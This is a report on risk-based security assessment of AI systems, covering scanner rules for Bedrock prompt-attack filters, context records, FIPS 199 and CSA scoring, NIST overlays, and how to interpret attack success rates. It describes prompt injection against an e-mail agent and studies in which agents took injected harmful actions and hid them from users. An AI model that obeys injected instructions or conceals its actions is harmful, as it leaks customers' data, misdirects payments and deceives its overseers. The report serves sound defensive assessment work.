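# Risk-based AI security assessment: deciding which measurement results are findings

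## Measurements, conditions and findings

In an AI security assessment, assessors examine an AI system and the software and accounts around it to find out how someone could attack or misuse it and whether its safeguards would hold. They read configuration settings, check that the required controls (technical or organisational safeguards) exist, and run test attacks. This produces a long list of results, few of which are enough on their own to decide whether anyone must act. In a risk-based assessment, the assessor decides by considering what harm each result could lead to, given how the system is used, and how probable that harm is.

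Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running AI models, lets companies attach a "guardrail", a set of filters on a model's inputs and outputs. One filter looks for prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that an administrator sets the filter's strength to none, low, medium or high, and chooses whether it blocks an attack or only detects it. Prowler, an open-source scanner that compares cloud settings with a list of requirements, has a rule for this filter called *Configure Prompt Attack Filter with the highest strength for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A guardrail fails the rule at any strength below high, and every failure is assigned the severity "high".

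Suppose two companies both leave the filter at medium. One runs a chatbot that answers employees' questions about the canteen menu. Only employees can send it messages, and it can only read the menu and reply. An employee who gets past the filter sees a silly or offensive answer on their own screen. The other company runs an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending e-mail or changing records. This agent reads customers' mail, looks up their orders, pays refunds and writes back. Anyone who knows the company's address can send text to the model. A stranger could send a complaint that includes an instruction to forward another customer's order history. If the filter misses the instruction and no other control stops it, the agent will send the history.

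The scanner reports the same failure with the same severity for the canteen chatbot and the e-mail agent because the check reads only one value in the guardrail's configuration. The two systems differ in who writes the input, what the model can read and what it can do, none of which is recorded in that configuration. Goldberg and Engelberg (2026), in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, describe such a rating as static, because the rule assigns it before it is applied to any environment. "High" may be reasonable as a general warning, but it is too high for the chatbot. For the agent, it doesn't account for the most serious risk. Prowler's note on the risk mentions harmful or sensitive content reaching end users, but not what a model with tools might do.

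### The terms

Seven words carry most of the reasoning from a failed check to a decision.

| Term | Meaning | In the e-mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | An observed result about a system, such as a configuration value, a control test result or an attack success rate (the share of test attacks that achieved their stated goal) | The filter strength reads "medium" |
| Criterion | The requirement or expectation against which the assessor compares a measurement | Prowler's rule that the strength must be HIGH |
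| Condition | The state of the system that a measurement reveals, before anyone has judged whether it matters | The agent reads mail behind a filter below its strongest setting |
| Context | The facts about a system's use and surroundings that change what a condition is worth: purpose, users, data, permissions, exposure and other controls | Strangers write to it; it can open order records and pay refunds |
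| Impact | The harm that would follow if someone exploited the condition, or if the safeguard failed, in this use | Customers' data in a stranger's hands, money paid out wrongly |
| Likelihood | How probable it is that the harm occurs, given exposure, attackers and existing controls | Depends on how much hostile mail arrives and how much gets past the filter and any later check |
| Finding | A condition that, on the evidence, needs a decision from someone with authority over the system | The weak filter, once the assessor has shown that hostile mail can lead to a refund or a leak |

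People choose the criteria for a check, and their choices can differ even for the same filter. *Bedrock Agent Guardrails should have the Prompt Attack filter enabled*, a rule from the monitoring software company Datadog, requires high sensitivity, as Prowler does, but also requires the filter to block attacks in both text and images. A guardrail that is set to HIGH but only detects attacks would meet Prowler's requirement as written and fail Datadog's. A report that a check failed is therefore incomplete unless it names the check. Attack success rates usually come with no criterion at all, so a rate of 4 per cent is neither a pass nor a failure until someone sets the highest acceptable rate for that use.

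Impact and likelihood come from ordinary risk management. *Conducting the Engagement*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's auditing standards, tells auditors to judge a deficiency by the magnitude of its impact and how likely it is to occur, and ties both to whether the audited body can achieve its objectives. That is a little narrow for AI systems. A leak of a customer's order history harms the customer even if the company still meets its objectives, so in this report impact includes harm to people outside the organisation.

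An assessment should also distinguish likelihood from possibility, because an attack may be feasible against a system that no attacker can reach. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) score how feasible an attack technique is under the controls they can observe, and they state that the score is neither a probability nor a forecast of incidents.

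### What assessors measure in an AI system

The model, the trained network that turns input into output, is only one part of what assessors examine. They send it hostile prompts and count how many succeed, and they check which version is running and where it came from. Much of the other evidence is ordinary engineering paperwork. Huang and colleagues draw on configuration files, build logs, vulnerability scan reports, records of where components came from, and documentation of models and datasets.

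An assessor also reads the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, for secrets that should not be there and for limits that nothing else enforces. If the prompt tells the e-mail agent never to refund more than 50 euros, the model can still disobey, whereas a cap in the payment software holds even when the model follows a stranger's orders.

Many systems also search a store of documents and paste the relevant passages into the model's input. For these systems, it is important to measure what the store contains and who can write to it. Tenable's *Findings*, a help page for a product that monitors companies' use of AI, gives "Agent has sensitive data in his knowledge base" as an example of an alert. Write access is easier to overlook, but someone who can add a file to the store can attempt prompt injection without sending the model a message.

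Tools are the functions the model can call, such as "send e-mail" or "issue refund". Identities are the accounts and keys under which those calls run, and they determine what a call can access or do. An assessor has to consider both, because a database tool that looks dangerous may run under an account with access to only one harmless table, and a seemingly low-risk search tool may run under an administrator's account.

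Hosting covers the cloud account, servers, network and settings such as the guardrail. Conventional scanners mostly examine hosting, but AI systems add some pitfalls. For example, Datadog notes that a Bedrock agent can have several aliases, each pointing to a fixed version with its own guardrail configuration. An assessor who inspects the guardrail behind one alias therefore still doesn't know how the others are configured.

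Logs record prompts, answers and tool calls. Assessors check whether logs exist, because without them nobody can tell whether an attack has already worked. They also check what the logs contain, because passwords and access keys that users paste into prompts end up there.

A prompt injection passes through several of these parts before it does harm. The text arrives by mail or in a retrieved document, the model follows it, and a tool carries out the action under an identity that has permission to do so. Measuring one part seldom shows whether an injection can get through all of them. GAO auditors similarly evaluate control deficiencies in general both individually and in aggregate, considering how they are related. A medium filter and an uncapped refund tool might each look tolerable alone but not together.

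### Competing meanings of "finding"

The word "finding" causes more trouble than any other in this field, because the organisations that use it mean quite different things.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose control assessments many American agencies and contractors follow, uses "finding" most broadly. It counts the result of any determination an assessor makes as a finding, either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". In *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), one requirement about privileged accounts is split into three statements, each needing its own determination, so it yields three findings even in a system with nothing wrong. According to Ross and Pillitteri, "other than satisfied" points to potential anomalies that the organisation may need to address, or it may mean that the assessor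 could not get enough information to decide. The number of NIST findings is therefore a poor guide to how many problems a system has.

NIST did not intend pass/fail tallies to replace judgement. When it announced the draft of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it wrote that control assessments are not about "checklists, simple pass/fail results". OSCAL, NIST's data format for exchanging assessment results, has separate entries for observations, risks and findings, and a finding results from the observations and risks.

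Scanner makers mostly use "finding" for the raw output. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, defines a finding as "the observable record of a security check or security-related detection". Tenable defines it as a raw, individual alert that "may not be actionable" on its own, and lets users mark one as a "benign positive", which is expected behaviour that only looks suspicious. Each alert still has a severity, and Tenable lists attempted prompt injection among its examples of High. Attempts against the canteen chatbot and the e-mail agent would fit that example equally well.

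Even a single vendor can use "finding" in two senses. AWS's *Security Hub concepts* describes an "exposure finding", which the product generates only when signals about a resource together indicate an exposure. Its example is a server that is reachable from the internet and has software vulnerabilities that are highly likely to be exploited. If a resource has too few such traits, the product generates no exposure finding, however many ordinary findings the resource has. An exposure finding is much closer to a judgement about risk than an ordinary finding is, but it still rests on technical signals and includes nothing about what the server is for.

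GAO's *Requirements* for findings list four elements: the criterion, the condition, the cause of the difference between them, and the effect or potential effect of that difference. An auditor needs to develop only the elements that the audit's objectives call for, so an audit meant only to establish the current state of a programme can stop at the condition. A scanner's output does not include the effect. For the weak filter, the effect would be the leaked order history, which cannot be determined from the guardrail's settings.

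The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) use "finding" in two ways. The glossary defines a finding as the determination that a gap exists between criteria and condition. The working standards call such a gap only a "potential" finding. The auditor must then consider its likelihood and impact, must report it as a finding if it exposes the organisation to a significant risk, and has discretion over lesser risks.

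From here on, a finding means a condition that, on the evidence, needs a decision from someone with authority over the system. This is close to the meaning in the IIA's working standards. The scanner makers' meaning would give the canteen chatbot and the e-mail agent one finding each, and readers of the two reports would have to redo the assessor's work to learn which one deserves attention. The definition used here also includes problems that no rule covers. For example, the e-mail agent might pass every check in a scanner's catalogue and still pay refunds without any limit, and somebody ought to decide whether that is acceptable.

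Using "finding" in this narrower sense requires judgement, so two assessors may disagree, and an assessor under pressure could dismiss an awkward result by declaring that it is not a finding. The assessor therefore keeps on file each measurement that does not become a finding, with the reason. Where a contract or regulation requires NIST's two marks, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", the assessor still gives them. "Other than satisfied" then means that a criterion was not met or that information was missing, and the assessor must still decide whether this is a finding in the narrower sense.

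### The order of the work

The assessor's work runs through six steps.

1. Record the use. The assessor writes down the system's purpose, users, data, permissions, exposure and other controls, with the evidence for each. This is the context record, and it comes first because every later step draws on it.
2. Read the measurement. What did the check or test observe, against which criterion, and on which version of the system? A filter strength of "medium" establishes a setting. It does not establish that any attack gets through.
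3. Test the path to harm. Starting from a place where an attacker could act, the assessor traces the route to an actual harm and looks for controls that would block it. With the canteen chatbot the route ends at the employee's own screen. Sometimes the tracing turns up a tool or an account that nobody had listed, and the context record needs correcting before the work goes on.
4. Rate. The assessor combines likelihood and impact, as they stand in this use, into a rating that takes the place of the scanner's severity.
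5. Decide whether the condition is a finding, that is, whether it needs a decision from the system owner (the person or body answerable for the system and its use) or from someone else with authority over it.
6. Report. The assessor writes up each finding with its evidence and names who must act. That person may order a repair, restrict the system, or record a risk acceptance, which is an authorised decision to leave the finding unremedied, wholly or for a time.

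## Recording how the system is used and what harm it could do

The context record contains the facts that distinguish the canteen chatbot from the e-mail agent. The assessor fills it in before interpreting any results, partly because the results can bias the description. After reading forty failed checks, an assessor may describe the system as more dangerous than it is, or as less dangerous if it is due to launch the following week.

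### The context record

Nine entries cover most systems. Each needs evidence from the running system, because people tend to describe the system they approved or meant to build.

| Entry | Evidence that confirms it | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A sample of real conversations or jobs, read beside the approval document | Copying the owner's description of the intended use when staff have found other uses |
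| Users | Account list and sign-in records | Leaving out contractors, shared accounts or a partner company |
| Who can supply input | A trace of every channel that puts text in front of the model | Counting only the people who type into the chat window |
| Data reached | Permissions of the accounts behind the tools, tried out with a query | Trusting an outdated diagram that lacks a newer connection |
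| Actions allowed | Tool list exported from the live version | Using the list from the approval date and missing tools enabled later |
| Which actions staff can undo | A trial reversal in a test copy, with the time it took | Assuming that a "cancel" button reverses the harm |
| Human approval | Approval settings, and logs of what reviewers approved and refused | Quoting a policy that the software doesn't enforce |
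| Dependence on the output | Comparison of outputs with what staff then did | Accepting the label "advisory only" |
| Controls the supplier runs | Contract, audit report for that service, settings in the customer's account | Counting a control because the supplier offers it |

The entries for users and for input can be very different for an AI system. The e-mail agent may have six users, all customer service employees, while its input comes from strangers who write in and perhaps from a courier who types notes into the order system. The assessor therefore traces each input channel, including documents the system retrieves and text that tools return, back to whoever can write to it.

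The assessor records the data that the system's account has permission to read, even if the system usually reads less. If the agent normally looks up one order at a time but its database account can read the whole customer table, the assessor records the whole table. NIST (2026), in an outline of security controls for predictive AI, expects that the access required by people and machine accounts will change throughout a system's life, so every entry carries a date and a version. For the e-mail agent, the entry on actions might read: "Look up order, send reply, pay refund (no cap). Exported from live version 14 on 2 December. Owner had listed only the first two."

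Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has a governance framework for AI agents that ties the risk of an agent's actions to their scope, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy. The record covers reversibility separately because a list of permissions doesn't show it. The company may be able to stop a refund before the bank settles it, but it can't retrieve an order history emailed to a stranger. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists more of IMDA's factors, including the sensitivity of the domain, links to external systems and data, and the complexity of the task. The first two fit under purpose, input and data. Complexity is harder to record as a fact that someone could check.

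A system can require human approval without anyone properly reviewing the actions. A reviewer who approves two hundred refunds an hour isn't reading them, and the assessor can see that pace in the log's timestamps. The assessor also records which actions need approval, because a rule that a person must confirm refunds above 100 euros doesn't cover outgoing e-mail.

Dependence on the output can lead to harm even when the model has no tools. If nurses set doses by a model's figures, a wrong figure can injure a patient. Interviews help assess this dependence, but comparing the model's drafts with what staff sent helps more. If staff sent the last 300 drafts unchanged, either the drafts are very good or nobody checks them, and the assessor needs to find out which.

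Suppliers often run the model, some of the filters and the log storage. The customer may have to switch a protection on, as with the Bedrock prompt attack filter, so a supplier's brochure is weak evidence that the protection is active. A company's own controls need checking too. *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) notes that organisations don't apply every control to every system component. For example, a company-wide rule on log retention may not cover the server where the agent runs.

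Some entries will stay unconfirmed. The assessor marks these "stated by the owner, not confirmed" or "unknown", because someone who reads the record later cannot tell an unmarked guess from a fact.

### Impact levels under FIPS 199

The context record describes what could go wrong but doesn't grade the harm. US federal agencies grade it using NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199. Other organisations can use the same method.

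An agency takes each type of information in the system and considers three losses. A loss of confidentiality is unauthorised disclosure, a loss of integrity is unauthorised change or destruction, and a loss of availability is disrupted access or use. It grades each loss by the effect on the organisation's operations, its assets or individuals:

- **Low** means a limited effect. The organisation can still perform its primary functions, though noticeably less well, and any harm to people is minor.
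- **Moderate** means a serious effect. The primary functions continue but with significantly reduced effectiveness, or people suffer significant harm that stops short of death or life-threatening injury.
- **High** means a severe or catastrophic effect. The organisation can't perform at least one primary function, or suffers major financial loss, or people may die.

Harm to individuals can include losing privacy that the law entitles them to.

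For each of the three objectives, the system takes the highest level that any of its information types received, which NIST calls the high-water mark. *Selecting Security Control Baselines*, a chapter of NIST's older control guidance, explains that a companion standard, FIPS 200, then uses the highest of those three values as the impact level of the whole system.

For the e-mail agent, the company might arrive at these values:

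| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order histories with names and addresses | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Customers' e-mails | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Published delivery terms | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| **System, by objective** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Low** |

Under FIPS 200, the agent is therefore a moderate-impact system. NIST (2020) provides a security baseline, or starting set of controls, for each of the three impact levels, so the agent's level determines which missing controls count as failures.

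A single overall rating hides a good deal of detail. A reader who sees only "moderate" can't tell that an outage would do little harm, and might give a failed backup test more weight than it deserves. The ratings differ more in one of NIST's own examples, a control system that distributes electricity to a large military installation. The system holds sensor data, for which a loss of integrity or availability would have high impact, and routine administrative information, which is rated low on all three objectives. The system as a whole is rated high. A condition that exposes only the administrative information, with no route to the sensor data, doesn't have a high impact just because both are in the same system.

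The more serious omission for AI is what the system can do. Suppose the company removes the refund tool and has the agent draft replies for staff to send. The system still holds the same types of information, so the table above doesn't change, even though a stranger can no longer trigger a payment or a leak by e-mail alone. In a footnote to FIPS 199, NIST acknowledges that running programs could have a security category of their own, but leaves them out because it assumes the information types already give an appropriate worst case. That assumption was fair for a system whose main job was to store records, but it is a poor one for an agent that can pay out money.

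An assessor can correct for this within the method. In NIST's power example, the managers raised the confidentiality value from low to moderate because a breach might disclose system-level information or processing functions. The company with the e-mail agent could likewise raise the integrity value to high if uncapped refunds could empty its account, and write the reason beside the new value.

Moderate is also a wide band that can include both a leak of shoppers' addresses and one that leads to people losing their jobs. The control text reproduced in *RA-2 Security Categorization* lets organisations subdivide the levels if they want finer distinctions, and has them revisit the categorisation throughout the system's development life cycle. Because even a subdivided level describes how bad a breach could be and not how likely it is, it can't by itself rate a single condition. NIST intends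 the categories to be used with information about threats and vulnerabilities.

### The Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit body that publishes security guidance, starts from what a system can do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025), released in November of that year, sorts systems into low, medium and high risk according to the worst outcome if the system errs or someone misuses it. The assessor scores four dimensions from 1 to 3 and multiplies them:

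Systems risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

The last column shows how an assessor might score the e-mail agent.

| Dimension | What the assessor considers | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | E-mail agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System criticality | What breaks if the system is unavailable, wrong or hostile | A convenience feature | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it | 2: staff could answer the mail themselves |
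| Autonomy | How far it can act without human approval | A person reviews its recommendations | It chains tools, launches jobs or adapts its behaviour | 3: it looks up orders, pays and replies unaided |
| Access permissions | What it can read, write, execute or delegate | Narrow, read-only access to nonsensitive data | It writes to production systems, changes policies or impersonates users | 2: customer records and one payment function |
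| Impact radius | The maximum plausible harm in one adverse scenario | Isolation and easy rollback limit the event | The harm spreads quickly and is hard to roll back | 2: leaked histories and wrong refunds |

The agent's score is 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24. The canteen chatbot would get 1 in every row, so its score would be 1.

Most of the evidence for the scores is already in the context record. For criticality, CSA suggests business process maps, the share of revenue that depends on the system, recovery-time requirements, and whether the organisation would have to notify a regulator of an incident. For permissions, it tells assessors to list the identities, scopes and access tokens in use and then work out what these give access to. Autonomy depends on the actions available and the limits that the software enforces, and a "human in the loop" alone isn't enough to lower the score.

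CSA sees multiplication as an advantage because modest restrictions lower the score quickly. If the company required approval for sensitive actions, autonomy might fall to 2 and the score to 16. A firm cap on refunds and a limit of one order record per conversation might then cut the impact radius to 1 and the score to 8, a third of its original value. A security team can use this to compare possible repairs before building any.

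The total needs careful interpretation, though. The scores are ranks, so a 2 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 1. A second assessor might consider payment software a production system and give the e-mail agent a 3 for permissions, which would raise the total from 24 to 36. The dimensions also overlap. CSA defines impact radius as the harm possible "given the permissions and autonomy you granted", so a broad permission can raise both the permissions score and the impact radius score.

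A low score in one dimension can also hide the risk of serious harm. A tool that recommends drug doses from figures a doctor types in changes nothing itself and needs no access to hospital records, so it might score 3 for criticality, 1 for autonomy, 1 for permissions and 3 for impact. The product of those scores is 9, while a system that scores 2 in every dimension gets 16. Yet CSA rightly includes a system that recommends medication doses in its examples of high-risk AI, because clinicians might trust it blindly. The product understates this risk, which is a reason to keep the "dependence on the output" entry in view when scoring.

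CSA scores an agent that can change access rules in a live system at 3, 2, 3 and 3 and gives a total of 48, but those scores multiply to 54, and no four whole numbers from 1 to 3 multiply to 48. The Cloud Security Alliance's earlier announcement, *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), has the same 48. The text also calls the scale "five-point", but the scoring table has three points. A bigger problem for users is that CSA's web edition gives no cut-off scores between the tiers, so no rule makes a score of 24 "medium". An organisation has to set its own boundaries or compare the system with CSA's examples. For example, CSA considers a shop's support chatbot that issues refunds by preset rules to be medium risk, because the company can correct its mistakes. The e-mail agent is similar, except that its refunds have no cap and a leak can't be undone.

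CSA recommends keeping all four scores and the reasoning behind them, since two systems with the same total can be risky in different ways. This is worth doing even if an organisation ignores the total.

The tier then determines how much of CSA's AI Controls Matrix applies. The matrix is a catalogue of more than 240 control objectives in 18 domains, from identity management to model security. A low-risk system needs a core subset: a governance policy, basic data protection, access control and simple output testing. A periodic management review can replace a formal audit. A medium-risk system needs most of the catalogue, including tests against hostile input, change control for model updates, thorough logging and plans for AI-specific incidents. A high-risk system must meet every relevant control, have independent audits at least once a year and give people a way to override or stop it.

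The tier therefore determines which criteria the assessor applies. If nobody has tested the canteen chatbot against hostile prompts, the assessor records that fact, but the gap may not breach any low-tier requirement. The same gap in the e-mail agent would breach the medium tier's requirements. CSA describes the three sets of controls only in general terms and gives "150 of the AICM controls" as an example for a medium-risk system, so the organisation still has to record which controls it chose. It also has to score the system again at each renewal and after any material change. CSA warns that integrations and autonomy tend to expand. For example, adding a refund tool in March would make a January score out of date.

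### NIST's overlays for types of AI use

NIST is developing overlays to vary criteria by the type of AI use. An overlay adapts a control baseline to a particular technology or setting. It can add or remove controls, fill in values that the general text leaves open, or explain what a control means in that setting. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and proposes five use cases: generative AI such as assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

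The method Pillitteri and Vassilev presented in 2025 starts with a use case and a risk assessment for it. NIST then selects and tailors controls for those risks, and compares these controls with those an organisation already has to find gaps. NIST expects securing AI to be largely similar to securing other software, so many of the controls are familiar.

The use cases distinguish systems by facts that belong in a context record. For generative AI used by a company's own staff, Pillitteri and Vassilev separate models the company hosts from models a third party hosts, then ask whether the system retrieves local documents, web pages or both. For predictive AI, NIST proposes two cases. One system uses proprietary sensor data to predict when machines will fail. The other screens job applicants' CVs, which members of the public supply.

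NIST's January 2026 outline for predictive AI shows how tailoring can change individual criteria. The moderate baseline already requires least privilege, where each account has only the access it needs. The outline explicitly extends this to services and AI agents, and suggests separate identities for the systems that train, run and monitor a model. For vulnerability scanning, it proposes a scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. A company that scans monthly but doesn't rescan after replacing its model could meet a monthly criterion and fail this one. The outline also adds controls that the moderate baseline lacks, such as one to prevent people from stealing model information and training data through ordinary use of the application.

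All of this assumes that the system has moderate impact under FIPS 199 and that the moderate baseline is already in place. This assumption suits the e-mail agent reasonably well but would be too high a starting point for the canteen chatbot. NIST has asked for comments on it and intends to revisit it.

The publication dates have slipped. NIST first aimed for a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By January 2026, it planned to issue drafts of the overview and the predictive AI overlay by that fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June. The volume on agents was to come last, and NIST planned to finalize the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays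 for Super Intelligence Systems*, still lists the five use cases as proposed, and its newest overlay text is the January outline. Older documents keep the name COSAiS, so an assessor may see both names.

NIST is also revising the list of attacks behind the overlays. It has been mapping controls to its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

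An assessor who examines the e-mail agent in December 2026 therefore has no NIST overlay for agents to test it against, and even a finished overlay would be voluntary. The assessor can start from the moderate baseline, borrow suitable wording from the January outline, and add criteria for what the agent can do, such as a cap on refunds. The context record should name the source of each criterion, and the final report shouldn't describe the agent as meeting or failing "the NIST overlay".

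## Reading control tests, configuration checks and attack tests

Once assessors have the context record, they turn to the results, nearly all of which come from control tests, configuration checks or attack tests. These results are easy to overstate. A manager may cite a guardrail's "high" setting as proof that attacks fail, or the failure of every test attack as proof that the system is secure.

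### Control tests

NIST's procedures for testing controls are in Special Publication 800-53A. NIST (2022) published the current version, Revision 5, in January of that year and patched it in November 2023. An assessor whose copy is titled *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* has Revision 4, which NIST has withdrawn.

A procedure breaks a control into determination statements. Ross and Pillitteri derived three from 800-53A for privileged accounts, which have administrator-like powers: the organisation has defined which people or roles may hold such accounts, nobody else holds one, and the holders use an ordinary account for ordinary work.

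Suppose the e-mail agent's tools run under a database administrator's account. If the company never wrote down who may hold such an account, the first statement fails and the assessor has nothing to check the second against. If the company has a list and the agent isn't on it, the second statement fails. The company would fix the first problem by writing a policy and the second by giving the agent a different account. The owner can't tell which fix is needed from a report that reads "privileged accounts: failed".

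NIST gives assessors three methods for gathering evidence. The table applies them to a rule that a person must approve any refund above 100 euros.

| Method | What the assessor does | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads the policy, the approval settings and the log of past approvals | The rule exists, and the software is set to enforce it |
| Interview | Asks the staff who approve refunds how they decide | The staff know the rule and can describe how they apply it |
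| Test | Requests a refund of 150 euros in a test copy | The software held this refund, in this version |

Examining a mechanism includes observing it as well as reading about it. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, written for older revisions, distinguishes reading a document about a mechanism from observing the mechanism itself. An assessor who has only read the supplier's description of the approval queue has weaker evidence than one who has seen a refund held there.

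Each method also has a depth, which is how rigorously the assessor looks, and a coverage, which is how much the assessor looks at. Both can be basic, focused or comprehensive. A basic document review checks for required content and obvious errors, while a comprehensive test assumes substantial knowledge of the system's internals, including source code. Basic coverage uses a representative sample, focused coverage adds items especially important to the question, and comprehensive coverage uses an even larger sample.

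A result of "satisfied" needs to be reported with the depth and coverage of the assessment. If an assessor looked briefly at five of a company's sixty service accounts, and the agent's account wasn't among the five, the result is poor evidence about the agent. NIST doesn't prescribe how many objects to assess. According to *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of notes on Revision 5, the quality of the results depends on how sound the reasons were for choosing the assessment methods and objects.

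When a system inherits a control, such as a company-wide sign-on service, the assessor checks only whether the system uses it. According to the notes, the service itself belongs in another assessment. An agent that calls its tools with a key stored in a file, for example, may not be using the sign-on service.

"Other than satisfied" can mean that a control failed or that evidence is missing, so the assessor should write the reason beside the mark. If the software pays the 150-euro refund at once, the control doesn't work, and the assessor looks at what the failure could lead to. If the company has no test copy and the approval log for the period is missing, the assessor needs more evidence. The control stays "unknown" in the context record until that evidence arrives.

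According to the notes on Revision 5, the failure of one control, or sometimes of several, may not affect the overall protection an organisation needs. For example, if the payment software refuses every refund above 50 euros, a broken approval step for refunds above 100 euros adds little risk.

### Configuration checks

The value that a configuration check reads is usually beyond dispute, but the assessor has to establish its effect separately.

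Before considering the filter's strength, the assessor needs to confirm that the setting applies to the version customers use, and then find out which text the filter checks. A filter that checks users' messages may never check the documents and order notes that the agent's tools fetch, and an injection can arrive in the messages or in the fetched text.

To measure the effect, an assessor can send the same messages through the filter at each setting and keep everything else fixed. Suppose the assessor sends 200 e-mails that contain an injection and the same 200 e-mails without it. At medium, the filter stops 170 of the injected e-mails and 2 of the clean ones. At high, it stops 182 injected e-mails and 24 clean ones. Moving to high would stop 12 more attacks in this set and hold back 22 more genuine complaints. Prowler's rule would still fail the medium setting, but the company would know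 what it would gain and lose by complying.

The clean copies matter because a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test how well models detect injections in web pages. Most of the injections came from live websites. The general-purpose model with the best detection score wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of the clean pages. A small detector that the researchers trained for this task was right about 98 per cent of the time when given the pages as HTML, the code behind a web page, and about 93 per cent when given them as Markdown, a simpler text format. A filter may therefore perform differently from its test results in a system that gives it text in another format.

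Chen and colleagues also found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. An agent with the setting "Injection detection: enabled" can therefore still obey injections, unless other software acts on the detector's warning.

### What an attack success rate counts

Researchers calculate attack success rates with different denominators. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which the denominator is the number of harmful requests. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse.) The tester tries each request up to a set number of times and counts the request as a success if at least one attempt works.

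Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, calculate the attack success rate by dividing successful attacks by attempts. They use data from a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant instructions in the e-mails, files and web pages that agents read. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the 13 models, 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts succeeded. Those same attempts produced at least one success in 13 of the 37 scenarios tried on that model, or 35 per cent.

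*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) uses a third measure, "ARR@150", which is the share of scenarios in which none of the attacker's first 150 attempts succeeded. The attacker could adapt each attempt to the results of earlier ones.

Whichever fraction the assessor uses, six facts have to accompany it. For a test of the e-mail agent, they might look like this:

| Fact | Entry |
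|---|---|
| Goal | The agent pays a refund to the tester's account |
| Attacker's access | Can send e-mail and read the replies; can't see the system prompt or the tool list |
| Number of trials | 40 different e-mails, 10 runs each, with the agent reset before every run |
| Model version | Agent version 14, with the supplier's exact model name and settings |
| Safeguards switched on | Prompt attack filter at medium, set to block; no cap on refunds |
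| How the tester judged success | The payment record in the test copy shows the refund |

The method of judging responses can change the measured success rate more than the attack does. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data and tried them on each of three models. A keyword check, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, counted 144 of the 150 responses (96.0 per cent) as successes. A language model that followed a detailed scoring guide counted 4 (2.7 per cent). When the researchers read one model's 50 responses, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which involved no refusal but gave an attacker nothing useful. Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement between judges doesn't alone show which one is wrong, so somebody has to read a sample of the responses.

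Success is easier to judge when an agent acts, because the tester can check whether the action took place. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), a run counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole malicious objective. The reviewers separately recorded whether the agent had warned the user. Dziemian and colleagues made concealment part of success in most scenarios, so an agent that took the harmful action and then mentioned it usually counted as having resisted. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant model, about 16 per cent of attempts led to the harmful action. Roughly half of those also met the concealment criteria, so the published rate was 8.5 per cent. The higher figure is more relevant to a company whose agent pays refunds without supervision, because the refund is paid whether or not the agent mentions it.

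The competition's participants also had better access than most real attackers. They could see the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real deployments.

Testers may also remove safeguards on purpose. In the agent-swarm experiments, the Gemini models ran without safety classifiers or the defences that normally surround them. This is reasonable for studying the model itself, but the results don't apply to a product with those defences switched on. Model settings also affect results. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a fixed set of attacks on Kimi K2, 35 per cent succeeded with step-by-step reasoning off and 30 per cent with it on.

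The effort spent is also worth recording for attack tests, as it is for conventional penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break into a system. The notes on Revision 5 call for a stated level of effort, in time and resources, and treat the effort a break-in took as an indicator of the system's resistance. Two days of testing without a break-in is much weaker evidence of resistance than two months.

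### Clean runs and repeated attempts

Suppose that none of 100 test attacks on the e-mail agent succeeds. If every attack has the same chance p of success, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success at all is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

If an agent resists all 100 attacks in a test, the result rules out only attack success rates above roughly 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because an agent that falls for 3 per cent of attacks would still resist all 100 about one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper bound. Twenty trials with no successful attack leave room for a rate of about 14 per cent, and it takes about 3,000 to bring the bound down to 0.1 per cent.

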